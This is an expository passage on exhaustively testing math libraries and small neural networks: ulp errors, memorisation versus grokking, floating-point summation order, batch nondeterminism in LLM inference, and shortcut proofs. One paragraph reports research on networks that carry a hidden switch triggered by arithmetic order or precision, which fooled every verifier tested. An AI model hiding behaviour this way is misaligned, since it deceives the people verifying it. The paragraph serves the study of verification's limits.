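Testers of mathematical libraries, which compute functions such as sine and logarithm, can run every input in one number format but not in another. Computers store these numbers in a fixed number of bits, so most results need rounding. Programmers measure the error in units in the last place, or ulps. One ulp is the gap between neighbouring representable numbers near the exact result. A correctly rounded answer is the representable number nearest to the exact one, so its error is at most half an ulp.

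In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) compared thirteen libraries. The 32-bit single-precision format has 2³² − 2²⁴ finite values, or about 4.3 billion. They ran single-precision functions of one variable on all of these values and compared the results with a more precise calculation. The 64-bit double-precision format has nearly 2⁶⁴ values, which would take more than 500 years to test at a billion per second, so they searched for large errors instead. The table gives some of their results for the GNU C library, in ulps.

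| Function | Single precision, maximum error | Double precision, largest error found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 0.502 | 0.511 |
| Natural logarithm | 0.818 | 0.520 |
| Sine | 0.561 | 0.516 |
| Cube root | 0.500 | 3.67 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 0.500 | 2.21 |

No single-precision input gives this logarithm an error above 0.818 ulp. At least one double-precision input gives an error of about 0.520 ulp, but another may give a larger one, so we can't conclude that the double-precision logarithm has the smaller maximum error in ulps. The cube root does have a larger maximum error in double precision, because at least one input gives an error of about 3.67 ulps, which already exceeds the single-precision maximum, and further searching can only widen the difference.

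Comparisons between libraries have the same limitation. Intel's single-precision sine has a maximum error of 0.546 ulp, slightly lower than GNU's. In double precision, the largest errors found are 0.518 ulp for Intel and 0.516 ulp for GNU, but these figures don't establish which function has the smaller maximum error.

The search method of Gladman and colleagues divides the range of inputs in half, tests at least a million random inputs in each half, and continues in the half with the larger error. They prefer a variant that keeps about twenty promising intervals at each stage, so one unlucky sample is less likely to send the search in the wrong direction. When an interval becomes small enough, they test every input in it. They also test the worst inputs found for one library on all the others.

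This search works well if inputs with large errors lie close to others with fairly large errors. It could easily miss a single bad value surrounded by good ones. Earlier searches have also missed large errors. The GNU library's documentation lists the largest known errors for its functions, but Gladman and colleagues point out that people have since found larger errors for some of those functions.

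Another shortcut is to test every member of a smaller set. According to *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025), Katsuhisa Ozaki tested functions in several programming environments on single-precision inputs converted to double precision. The largest known errors ranged from 0.77 to 18,243 ulps across 27 functions. Even if such a test includes every single-precision value, it covers only about one double-precision value in four billion. The errors it finds are real, but finding only small errors doesn't limit how large the error could be on the other values.

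Even in single precision, a function of two variables has too many inputs to test them all. The power function *x*^*y* has about 2⁶¹ pairs of positive inputs whose results are neither too large nor too small for the format. Gladman and colleagues therefore had to use their search here too, so the single-precision result for this function is also only the largest error the search found.

Newer editions of the comparison show rapid improvement. In a February message, Zimmermann (2026, *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions*) reported that every one-variable function in the C99 standard except atan, cosh, sinh and tanh now had a correctly rounded double-precision version in at least one library. The August edition, which Zimmermann also announced, added more correctly rounded functions from the GNU and LLVM libraries. Nobody can run every double-precision input, so a guarantee of correct rounding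 in double precision has to come from reasoning about the function or its code. In their 2025 edition, Gladman and colleagues wrote that nearly all of LLVM's double-precision functions "seem to be correctly rounded", but they stated outright that its one-variable single-precision functions were.

### A memorised table also passes

A system could pass an exhaustive evaluation by memorising every answer, which is a common objection to the method. A table containing the correct answer for each of the 335,922 histogram lists would pass the complete test, though its creator would be unlikely to say that it had learned to count.

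In modular addition, the total wraps around to 0 when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 55 + 71 gives 13 because 126 − 113 = 13. There are 113² = 12,769 ordered pairs of inputs. A lookup table with 12,769 correct entries and a program that does the arithmetic both give the right answer for every pair, so no test of their answers on this domain can distinguish them.

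Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task using only some of the pairs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how, with a modulus of 113, the network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. After much more training, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

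A complete test would have given a low score during the delay. If a network memorises the 30% of pairs used in training and guesses on the rest, it gets about 1 in 113 of the rest right by chance, for a total score of about 31%. Memorising the training examples is enough to pass only if they cover the whole domain, or nearly all of it and the network guesses the rest correctly.

If the developer trains on all 12,769 pairs, the network can pass the complete test without working out any new answers. A network that passed would still be correct on every pair, and someone who needs modular sums could use it safely. But nobody could tell from its answers whether it would have got a pair right without seeing the answer during training, because every pair was in the training data.

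Correctness on the domain and generalisation from the training data are therefore separate questions. Measuring generalisation requires held-out inputs, which the developer sets aside before training and doesn't use to choose the network. A complete table is enough to measure both if the developer has kept a record of the training examples. Correctness is measured on the whole table, and generalisation within the domain is measured on the rows for inputs outside the training set. The generalisation figure is exact for one network and one division of the data. A claim about how well the training method generalises also covers other seeds and other divisions, so it again rests on a sample.

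The histogram repair doesn't clearly show that the networks generalise to the task's hardest cases. More than a quarter of the new training examples (60% of 45%) consisted of a single repeated value, and the domain has only 42 such lists, one for each combination of six values and seven lengths. The training data probably contained most of them, including most of the six lists that need a 7. The retrained networks might have learned those answers individually or learned to count, but either way they are correct on all 335,922 lists.

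Training on nearly the whole domain doesn't ensure a pass, either. Lee and colleagues drew about 50,000 examples, with repetition, from 10,000 possible inputs for their final two-digit addition network. Even if only 40,000 of these went into training, they would have covered well over 90% of the domain. The selected network still got only 76.3% of complete answers right on its sampled test. Lee and colleagues didn't keep the training and test inputs separate, so the score doesn't measure generalisation.

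Researchers can sometimes distinguish memorisation from calculation by examining a network's weights and internal signals. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did modular addition with trigonometry. The method treats numbers as angles on a circle, which wrap around just as modular sums do. For inputs *a* and *b*, each possible answer *c* gets a score of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

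where *k* is a whole number from 1 to 112. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the correct modular sum. With one value of *k*, the best wrong answers score about 0.998, so the network adds scores for several values of *k* to make the correct answer stand out.

Nanda and colleagues also measured how the network's performance changed when they removed the signals for the important values of *k*, or kept only those. Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on unseen pairs suddenly rose. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the trigonometric method grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, which it later discarded. One explanation in the survey is that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the more efficient of the two solutions.

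A user who needs sums modulo 113 doesn't need to know that the network computes them with trigonometry if it has already answered all 12,769 pairs correctly. A researcher who wants to use the same training method with a much larger modulus does need to know, because listing every pair as a training example soon becomes impractical. A modulus of a million gives 10¹² pairs.

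## When running every input amounts to a proof

Suppose a network gives the right answer on every input in a complete run. Someone who wants to rely on it needs a stronger claim, that the system in use will be correct whenever it receives an input from the declared domain. Let *t*(*x*) be the system's answer during the test, *r*(*x*) the reference's answer, *s*(*x*) the specified answer and *u*(*x*) the answer a user gets later. The stronger claim needs

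*u*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) for every *x* in the domain.

The run checks only the equality in the middle, and only for the inputs that the enumerator generated. The rest depends on four premises:

- The enumerator generated every input in the domain.
- The reference gave the correct answer for each one.
- The artifact that the tester ran is the one people use.
- That artifact gives the same output every time it receives the same input.

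If all four hold, the run is a proof by cases.

### Missing inputs

An independent count catches most faults in an enumerator, but it has to be a count of the right domain. Lee and colleagues found no failures in their double histogram program on lists of up to seven values. However, the generator for its training data produced lists of up to eight. The check therefore omitted all 6⁸ = 1,679,616 lists of eight values, five times as many as all the shorter lists together. Their claim is accurate because they state the limit, but it doesn't cover every list that might have appeared in training.

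Lee and colleagues also combined exhaustive running with a solver, which searches for an input that satisfies a set of logical conditions. They used the solver for lists of up to six values. It didn't finish within eight hours on lists of seven values, so they ran the program on all 279,936 of those. The solver works on formulas that describe the program, so its part of the result depends on those formulas being accurate. Lee and colleagues ran the program on any counterexample the solver proposed, which exposes false alarms. This check can't catch a real failure hidden by an error in the formulas, because the solver then proposes no counterexample.

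### A wrong reference

The day-of-week network of Bhattacharjee and colleagues was originally off by one day on every date, because the language model that wrote its weights had set one constant to 4 instead of 5, working from memory. Correcting that constant made the network right on all 292,194 dates.

The mistake was obvious because the reference didn't contain it. If the network and the reference had used the same wrong constant, the network would have scored perfectly on a complete run even though every output was wrong.

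A mistake shared by the network and the reference can't be found by testing more inputs, but it can be found by checking their answers against an independent source. For example, 1 January 2000 was a Saturday, and checking that one date would reveal the wrong constant. That check would miss some other shared mistakes. If the network and the reference both counted 2100 as a leap year, they could match a calendar for 2000 and still be wrong on every date from March 2100 onwards, which is 37% of the domain.

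For weekdays, the tester can avoid most of the arithmetic in the reference. Each date's weekday must follow the weekday of the date before it, so checking all 292,193 neighbouring pairs and one known date is enough to verify every answer. The network with the wrong constant would pass all the pair checks but fail on the known date. The tester still needs a correct list of dates, but the leap-year rule is short enough to check against a published source.

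A second reference helps only if its mistakes are different. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used one family of language models to write both the networks for their thirty new specifications and the program that scored those networks. The specifications gave every formula and table explicitly, which made a shared error of recall unlikely, but the same misreading of a sentence could still have affected both the networks and the program.

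The specification can be wrong too. A network that exactly matches an outdated tax schedule would pass a complete test against that schedule. The figures in the 2024 tax specification came from memory, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked all 14 thresholds and both standard deductions against the US Internal Revenue Service's announcement and found that they all matched.

### A different artifact

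Lee and colleagues' networks exist in three forms. During training, a soft model mixes several alternatives, for example by averaging information from several variables. A hard model selects one alternative for each choice, and an extraction step turns it into Python code. At one point in training, a soft model for addition got 90.50% of complete answers right, but the Python program extracted from the same saved weights got the answer digits right on only 14.16% of 5,000 examples.

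The soft model's score required the right filler symbols in unused positions as well as the right answer digits, while the program's score counted only the digits. Ignoring the filler can only raise a score, so this difference doesn't explain the drop.

A sample of almost any size would reveal a gap that large, but small changes can also matter. At one position in a frequency-ranking answer, a retrained program's two highest scores were 13.77100 and 13.76628. Rounding the program's scores to two decimals would make these two tie.

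Bhattacharjee and colleagues made 200 copies of each of four networks and changed one weight in each copy by setting it to zero, adding or subtracting one, or reversing its sign. Of the 800 copies, 567 gave a wrong output for at least one input in the domain. Random tests of 20,000 inputs missed 42 of these. Most of the missed copies came from the routing network, where one weight may affect only a small part of the address space.

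A proof about one set of weights therefore doesn't carry over to a retrained, compressed or converted version. A tester can publish a hash of the tested files, a short code that almost certainly changes if the files do, so users can check whether their copy matches. But identical files can give different answers on different machines.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

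Longer sums can give many more results, depending on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, all very close to the true total of zero. A unit in a neural network may add thousands of products, and the software divides this work differently depending on the hardware and the size of the job. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change the network's answer when two answers have nearly equal scores.

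A complete run in one order therefore proves nothing about the others. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) covers this case by defining a network's output in a given environment as the set of all outputs it could produce there, and requiring every output in the set to be acceptable.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the same idea to their tic-tac-toe network. In 33 of 694 positions, the network gives its best score to more than one move, so the move it plays depends on how the software breaks ties. They followed every tied move, which produced 1,264 games, and the network lost none of them.

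Szász and colleagues also show how someone could exploit the differences deliberately. Verifiers, programs that prove properties of neural networks, normally model an ideal network without rounding. But with rounding, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, calculated from left to right, gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. An attacker can build such a sum into a network and use the result as a switch for hidden behaviour. Szász and colleagues built networks with switches that depended on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. A complete run in one environment could also miss such a switch. Because these networks were designed to deceive, the results don't indicate how often ordinary networks behave differently after deployment.

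### When every order gives the same sum

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the order can't matter for some networks. Their theorem concerns float32, the 32-bit single-precision format, which keeps 24 binary digits. It can store every whole number from −2²⁴ to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) exactly. Dividing any of these numbers by a power of two uses no extra digits, so float32 can also store that many halves, quarters or other binary fractions exactly. The size of the fraction is the layer's grid.

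Take a unit with weights 1.5, −0.25 and 2 and a bias (a constant added to the sum) of 0.5. For the inputs 3, 4 and 1, it computes

(1.5 × 3) − (0.25 × 4) + (2 × 1) + 0.5 = 6.

All four terms are multiples of 1/4, so the grid is 1/4. In quarters, they are 18, −4, 8 and 2, and their absolute values add up to 32. In any order, each partial sum is therefore a whole number of quarters between −32 and 32, which float32 stores exactly. No partial sum is rounded, so every order gives 6.

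The theorem requires this for every unit and every input in the domain. Let *M* be the sum of the absolute values of a unit's terms, including the bias, measured in grid steps. If *M* never exceeds 2²⁴, every partial sum is exact regardless of the order of addition. If the three inputs in the example are digits from 0 to 9, the largest *M* is 54 + 9 + 72 + 2 = 137, far below the limit.

The unit's output lies on a grid that the next layer can use for its inputs. The usual step between layers replaces negative numbers with zero, which involves no rounding, so the same argument works layer by layer. The grid must also stay within the range of sizes that float32 can represent, as it easily does in all the tested networks. The float32 network then gives exactly the same answers as the ideal one, and a single complete run is a proof for every order.

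The theorem has to use absolute values because partial sums can be large even when the total is small. For example, the exact total of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but *M* is 2²⁵ + 1, and the order of addition changes the answer.

The largest *M* is 1,279 for the 8-bit arithmetic network and 1,297,920 for the day-of-week network. The second value is about a thirteenth of the limit, but more than a thousand times the bound of 1,024 that Bhattacharjee and colleagues had predicted for the numbers in that network. This is a good reason to calculate *M* instead of assuming that a small network has small sums.

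### Weights that need rounding

Float32 can't store a weight such as 0.01 exactly. It stores a nearby binary fraction with a very large denominator, so *M* becomes far too large for the theorem. For these networks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate how much rounding could change the output.

When a computer adds *n* products in float32, the total rounding error is at most *γ*_*n* times the sum of their absolute values, where *γ*_*n* = *nu*/(1 − *nu*) and *u* = 2⁻²⁴. Errors from one layer also pass into the next. If *W* holds a layer's weights, *b* its biases, *h* its exact inputs and *ε* the largest possible error in those inputs, the largest possible error in its outputs is

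|*W*|*ε* + *γ*_*n*(|*W*|(|*h*| + *ε*) + |*b*|).

The first part is the previous layer's error, magnified by the weights, and the rest is new rounding error. If the exact final output is further than this from the point where the answer would change, every order gives the same answer.

In the network that converts Roman numerals, only the last sum, of 33 terms, needs rounding. If the absolute values of those terms add up to 4,000, the error is at most about 4,000 × 33/2²⁴, or 0.008. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated that the output is always within 0.0088 of the correct value, including the error from storing weights inexactly. The answer is the whole number nearest the output, so an error would have to reach 0.5 to change it.

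A tax network has no such threshold, so the calculation only gives an upper limit on its error. Without rounding, the 2024 tax network would be within 2.1 cents of the correct tax. In float32, the error is guaranteed to be at most $1.90, while the largest error in an actual run at whole-dollar incomes was 18 cents. The guarantee is much looser because it allows for every rounding error pushing the result in the worst direction.

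### Settings that break the guarantee

Both results assume that every multiplication and addition uses float32 or a more precise format, with ordinary rounding to the nearest value. Developers often choose faster settings that violate this:

- TF32, a mode on some graphics processors that shortens numbers before multiplying them.
- Automatic conversion to a 16-bit format, either float16 or bfloat16.
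- "Fast-math" options that rearrange calculations into lower precision.
- Winograd and FFT convolution, which save time by calculating different intermediate values that the theorem doesn't cover.

None of these alters the weights file. The shortest-path network stores each distance as 4,096 minus the distance, so a distance of 5 becomes 4,091. Float16 can store only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096, so the network is wrong from the first step in that format. On a 40-cell corridor, the maze network made no errors in a 3,000-step test in float32, but it first went wrong at step 684 in float16 and step 88 in bfloat16.

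### The thirty new specifications

Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated thirty specifications, made up of ten check-digit schemes, ten routing tables, five calendars and five tax schedules. They show the difference between a proof for every order of summation and a complete run in one order. All 25 networks for the first three types were correct on their whole domains in any order. The check-digit domains contain up to 10¹⁴ inputs, so the proofs for those networks use a shortcut instead of running each input. Anyone can rely on all 25 networks on any machine that meets the arithmetic conditions.

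The five tax networks passed a weaker check. The scoring program ran them only at whole-dollar incomes, in one fixed float32 setting. No whole-dollar income in the domain gives an error above 11 cents in that setting, but the run doesn't cover fractional-dollar incomes, such as $50,000.50, or machines that add the numbers in a different order.

The rounding calculation gives limits of $0.94, $1.28, $1.46, $2.10 and $2.63 that hold for any order, so only one of the five is guaranteed to stay within the scoring rule's $1 tolerance. Without rounding, all five would be within 1.2 cents of the correct tax, so rounding causes most of the error in the fixed run.

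A proof about a particular network is valid whichever model wrote the network. The results are also evidence about the language model that wrote these networks, but for that purpose the thirty specifications are only a sample. Thirty passes out of thirty give a 95% lower confidence limit of 90.5% on its success rate, and 25 certified networks out of thirty give a limit of 68%. These limits assume that the specifications are independent, although they come from just four families. An open model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed 23 of the same thirty, or 25 when it could think for longer and run its code.

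### Language models at temperature zero

A language model set to temperature zero always picks the most probable token instead of choosing partly at random. Its output can still vary, even with a fixed random seed, though people commonly expect these two settings together to make results repeatable (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026).

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and eight with "New York City".

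The variation arises because servers combine requests from several users into a batch. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in. A tester who runs the same batch twice may therefore see identical answers even though users sending the same request don't.

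Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. In a separate speed test, the faster version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ran texts one at a time, repeated this as a control, and then ran the same texts in batches of 32. The repeat changed nothing. Batching changed the most probable next token at 320 of 32,640 positions in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in float32. In a separate float16 run, all 62 changes occurred where the scores of the top two tokens were less than 0.05 apart. A larger gap appears to protect the answer, as in the rounding calculation for the Roman numeral network, but the evidence here is a measurement,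 not a proven limit.

A repeat test can also show no differences only because of the settings used. With 512-token texts in bfloat16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 8, 16 and 32 had no effect on the gap between the top two scores. With 384 tokens, batches of 32 still had no effect, but batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap at about 54% of positions. A tester who tried only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that batching didn't matter.

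Batch size can change the order in which a model adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change its answer. This matters for exhaustive evaluation because testers run large domains in large batches to save time, while users may send one input at a time. The tester can use the same batch size as the deployed system, or use software that fixes the order of addition for both. Otherwise, the tester needs to prove that no possible rounding error can make a wrong answer score as high as the right one.

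### Random outputs

If a system chooses its answers at random by design, one correct run of an input doesn't show that the next will be correct. Each input *i* has its own failure rate *p*_*i*, which the tester has to estimate from repeated runs.

Suppose a domain has 1,000 inputs and the tester runs each one 100 times without a failure. If the runs are independent, the chance of this is at most

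e^(−100(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₁₀₀₀)).

The chance that every run passes falls below 5% when the inputs' failure rates add up to more than about 3%. If none fail, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rates add up to at most 3%, which makes the average at most 0.003%. But one input could account for the whole 3%, and a user who always sends that input would see a failure about once in 33 uses.

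The 3% limit applies to every input at once, but only because none of the 100,000 runs failed. To report a separate limit for each input even if others fail, a tester can allow each limit a 0.005% chance of being false, which keeps the chance that any limit is false below 5%. An input that passed all its runs then gets a limit of 1 − 0.00005^(1/100), or about 9.4%. This is about three times as high because the method has to work however the other 999 inputs turn out.

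Lowering the limit for every input to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs of each, or three million in total, all without a failure.

A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate the probability of a particular correct answer in one pass through that answer, without sampling. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Rounding and batching can shift these probabilities too, so the result holds only for the setting in which the tester measured them. For a task with a single correct answer, it is usually simpler to turn off random sampling and fix the order of addition, so that one run of each input is enough.

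## Covering a domain without running every input

Testing every input takes one run per input, which is infeasible for all 10¹⁶ sixteen-digit strings. A proof can still cover such a domain if the tester knows enough about how the system works to settle many inputs with one check. The tester also has to prove that this knowledge is correct, because the claim about the inputs that weren't run depends on it.

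### The zero-one principle

Sorting networks give the simplest example. A sorting network (not a neural network) is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the numbers at two positions in a list and swaps them if the larger comes first. Ten different numbers can arrive in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. By the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every list of ten zeros and ones also sorts every list of ten numbers, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests are enough.

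To see why, pick a threshold and replace every number in a list with 1 if it is above the threshold and 0 if it isn't. This replacement never puts a smaller number above a larger one, so a comparator gives the same result whether the replacement comes before or after it, and so does the whole network. Suppose the network fails on some list, so that its output has a number directly before a smaller one. If the threshold is between those two numbers, the network's output on the zero-one version of the list has a 1 directly before a 0, so it fails there too. Every faulty network therefore fails on at least one list of zeros and ones.

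For example, a network for sorting three numbers might compare the first and second positions, then the second and third, and stop. It turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1 and then into 2, 1, 3, which is not sorted. If numbers above 1.5 are replaced with 1 and the rest with 0, the input becomes 1, 1, 0, and the network returns 1, 0, 1, which is not sorted either.

The tester can skip the 11 of the 1,024 lists that are already in order, because comparators never change a sorted list. This leaves 1,013 lists to run.

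The principle applies only to systems built from comparators. The neural networks that Lee and colleagues trained to sort have 126 possible inputs made of zeros and ones, but passing all 126 would not prove that a network sorts the other 19,404 correctly. One of their programs turned six 3s into a list that starts with a 1, which no sorting network could do because comparators only reorder their inputs.

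### Addresses that a network can't tell apart

A neural network's weights can show that it treats many inputs alike, even though it has no comparators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this for their routing network, which reads a 32-bit address and decides where to send a packet. Each route in its table applies to all addresses that start with a given string of at most 20 bits. The network's weights for the last 12 bits are all exactly zero.

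Addresses with the same first 20 bits therefore get the same answer from the network, and the specification also requires them to get the same answer. One run checks 4,096 addresses, so 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 runs cover all 4.3 billion. The check took 23 seconds.

The argument needs both facts. If a route in the table depended on 24 bits, two addresses that the network can't tell apart could have different correct answers. The network would then be wrong on one of them, and a tester who ran only the other would miss the error.

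### Card numbers, step by step

The network for the Luhn check reads all sixteen digits, so none can be ignored. The check doubles every second digit, starting with the first, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. The card number is valid if the sixteen resulting digits add up to a multiple of 10. For example, if a number starts with 4 and 5, the total after two digits is 8 + 5 = 13.

A number that starts with 2 and 9 also has a running total of 4 + 9 = 13. If the same fourteen digits follow both beginnings, the two numbers will have the same final total, so both are valid or both are invalid. If the network also treats the two beginnings alike, the tester can follow one and drop the other.

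Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this with dynamic programming, a method that builds up an answer in stages and merges cases that can no longer differ. It works here because each digit adds its own fixed amount to every unit in the network's first layer, whatever the other digits are. The method goes as follows:

1. Start with an empty string, where every unit has its starting value and the total is 0.
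2. Add each of the ten possible digits and record the new value of every unit, along with the remainder when the total is divided by 10.
3. Merge any strings for which all these numbers match. What remains is a list of distinct states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other fifteen digits.
5. Run the rest of the network on each final state, and compare its answer with the remainder.

The researchers found 145 final states. This matches the number of possible totals, since each digit contributes from 0 to 9 and sixteen of them add up to anything from 0 to 144. The number of states grows slowly while the number of strings explodes:

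| Digits read | Strings | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 19 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 8 | 100 million | 73 |
| 16 | 10¹⁶ | 145 |

With one state per total, the method adds a digit only 10,960 times. In the last step, the network must output "valid" for the 15 totals that are multiples of 10 and "invalid" for the other 130.

The states include the remainder as well as the network's values, so merging can't hide an error. If two strings gave the network identical values but had different remainders, they would stay separate, and the last step would show that the network was wrong on one of them.

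This check also finds faults that a random sample would almost certainly miss. Only the string of sixteen 9s has a total of 144. A network that was wrong only for that total would fail on one input in 10¹⁶, but one of the 145 final checks would still reveal the error.

### Sudoku grids

For Sudoku, the researchers didn't have to go through any of the 9⁸¹ filled grids. The network classifies a filled grid as valid or invalid. It has 729 inputs, one for each digit in each cell, and 243 units in its middle layer. There are also 243 pairs of a group and a digit, since a grid has 27 groups of nine cells (the rows, columns and boxes) and nine digits.

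The reported numbers fit a simple design with one unit for each combination of a group and a digit. Each unit computes 1 minus the number of times its digit occurs in its group, and replaces negative results with 0. It therefore outputs 1 if the digit is missing and 0 if it is present. The network accepts the grid if all 243 units output 0. This design needs nine weights and a bias for each unit, plus 243 output weights and one output bias. The total is 2,674 nonzero parameters, the same number the network has.

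The proof first uses a program to compare all 177,878 of the network's parameters with the template, including the zeros, because one stray weight could change some answers. A counting argument then shows that the template is correct. If the nine filled cells in a group contain all nine digits, each digit occurs exactly once, so a grid with no digit missing from any group is valid. In a grid that breaks the rules, some group repeats a digit and therefore lacks another, and the unit for the missing digit detects its absence. The whole check takes less than a second.

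All three networks meet the conditions of the float32 theorem, so these results hold for any order of addition. But the tester now relies on the program that merges the states, as well as on the network and a reference, and a mistake in that program could hide an error in the network. The tester can reduce this risk by running the network on some random strings and checking that its answers match those that follow from the proof.

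Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used the certificates to reach a verdict on every altered copy they made by changing a single weight. Random testing did worst on the domains where running every input is impractical. It missed 29 of the 158 faulty routing networks and 12 of the 51 faulty card-number networks, but only one of the 358 faulty copies of the arithmetic and day-of-week networks, whose domains are small enough to run in full.

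### Asking a solver

A solver can discard groups of inputs without a person having to find the pattern. If the contents of three squares on a chessboard are enough to rule out an error, the solver can drop every board with the same contents on those squares.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a solver called Z3 to verify their chess network, which detects whether a king is in check. They wrote the contents of each square as true-or-false variables and each unit of the network as an integer formula. Then, for each square where the white king could stand, they used Z3 to search for an allowed board on which the network gives the wrong answer. Z3 proved that no such board exists for any of the squares, taking 63 seconds in total.

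Lee and colleagues found solving much slower for their double histogram program. The query for lists of six values took 5,923 seconds, an average of about an eighth of a second for each of the 46,656 lists. The solver failed to finish for lists of seven values, so they ran all 279,936 of those directly.

The chess domain is much larger, so size doesn't explain the difference. The language model wrote the chess network's weights, using small whole numbers and a regular layout. The double histogram program came from training and has 96 attention and lookup components in four layers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that checking this kind of network with a solver is hard in general, even when every weight is −1, 0 or 1.

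A solver's verdict depends on its encoding, which is the set of formulas that describe the program, the allowed inputs and the required answers. If the tester replays a counterexample on the actual program and gets a wrong answer, the program is faulty even if the encoding contains mistakes. When the program gave the right answer, Lee and colleagues excluded that input and ran the solver again, up to twenty times. They treated a query as inconclusive if it reached that limit or ran out of time.

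If the solver reports that no counterexample exists, there is nothing to replay. If the formulas for double histogram allowed the values 0 to 4 but not 5, the solver could correctly report that it found no errors, even though it had left out 31,031 of the 46,656 lists of six values. Formulas that describe the required answer too loosely have a similar effect, as with the frequency-ranking checker that didn't enforce the rule for ties.

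Lee and colleagues could have removed any dependence on the encoding by also running the 55,986 lists of one to six values, only a fifth of the number they ran directly. A solver is most useful when the domain is too large to run in full and the system is simple enough for the solver to finish.

### Compact proofs of accuracy

The proofs so far show that a system is correct on every input. A trained network may get some inputs wrong, or may be too complicated for such a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pursue the more modest goal of proving that a network's accuracy is at least some number, using less computation than running every input. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a network computes its answers from its weights.

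Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They chose lists of four because that was the longest length for which they could still run every input. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, and running them all takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy.

Each proof consists of a calculation and an argument. The calculation turns a network's weights into a number, and the argument shows that, for any network of this type, the number can't exceed the network's true accuracy. The researchers therefore had to write the argument only once and could repeat the calculation for each of the 151 networks. They measured a proof's length by the number of operations in the calculation.

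The transformers all work in much the same way. A single attention head gives each number in the list a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 47, 50 gets about 40 times as much weight as 47. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

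#### The first shortcut

Consider the list 10, 30, 50, 20. The correct answer is 50, and the network gets it right if every other answer scores lower. For each wrong answer, whether it scores lower depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each number in the list. The terms also depend on the last number, which plays a special role in the network. Let *F* be the combined terms for 50 and 20, *A* the term for 10, and *B* the term for 30. The wrong answer loses if

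*F* + *A* + *B* < 0.

Two simpler lists, 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20, have sums *F* + 2*A* and *F* + 2*B*. The average of these is the original sum, *F* + *A* + *B*, so if both are negative, the original sum must be negative too. If the network is right on the two simpler lists, it is also right on the original list, which the tester then doesn't have to run.

The tester can therefore focus on lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose them. The order of a list also slightly affects the sums, so the proof assumes the worst order. The whole calculation takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than a complete run, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31%.

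The guarantee is lower than the true accuracy because the proof must count some correct answers as failures. For example, if the network fails on 10, 10, 50, 20, the proof also counts 10, 30, 50, 20 as a failure, even though the network might get it right. On average, the proof allows for about 787,000 wrong answers, although the networks make only about 13,000.

#### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

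A still shorter proof treats all numbers far enough below the largest as one group and always assumes the worst member of that group, so it doesn't have to go through every combination of three numbers. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest, the proof counts the list as a failure.

| Method | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) |
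| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Shorter proof | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Shorter proof without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

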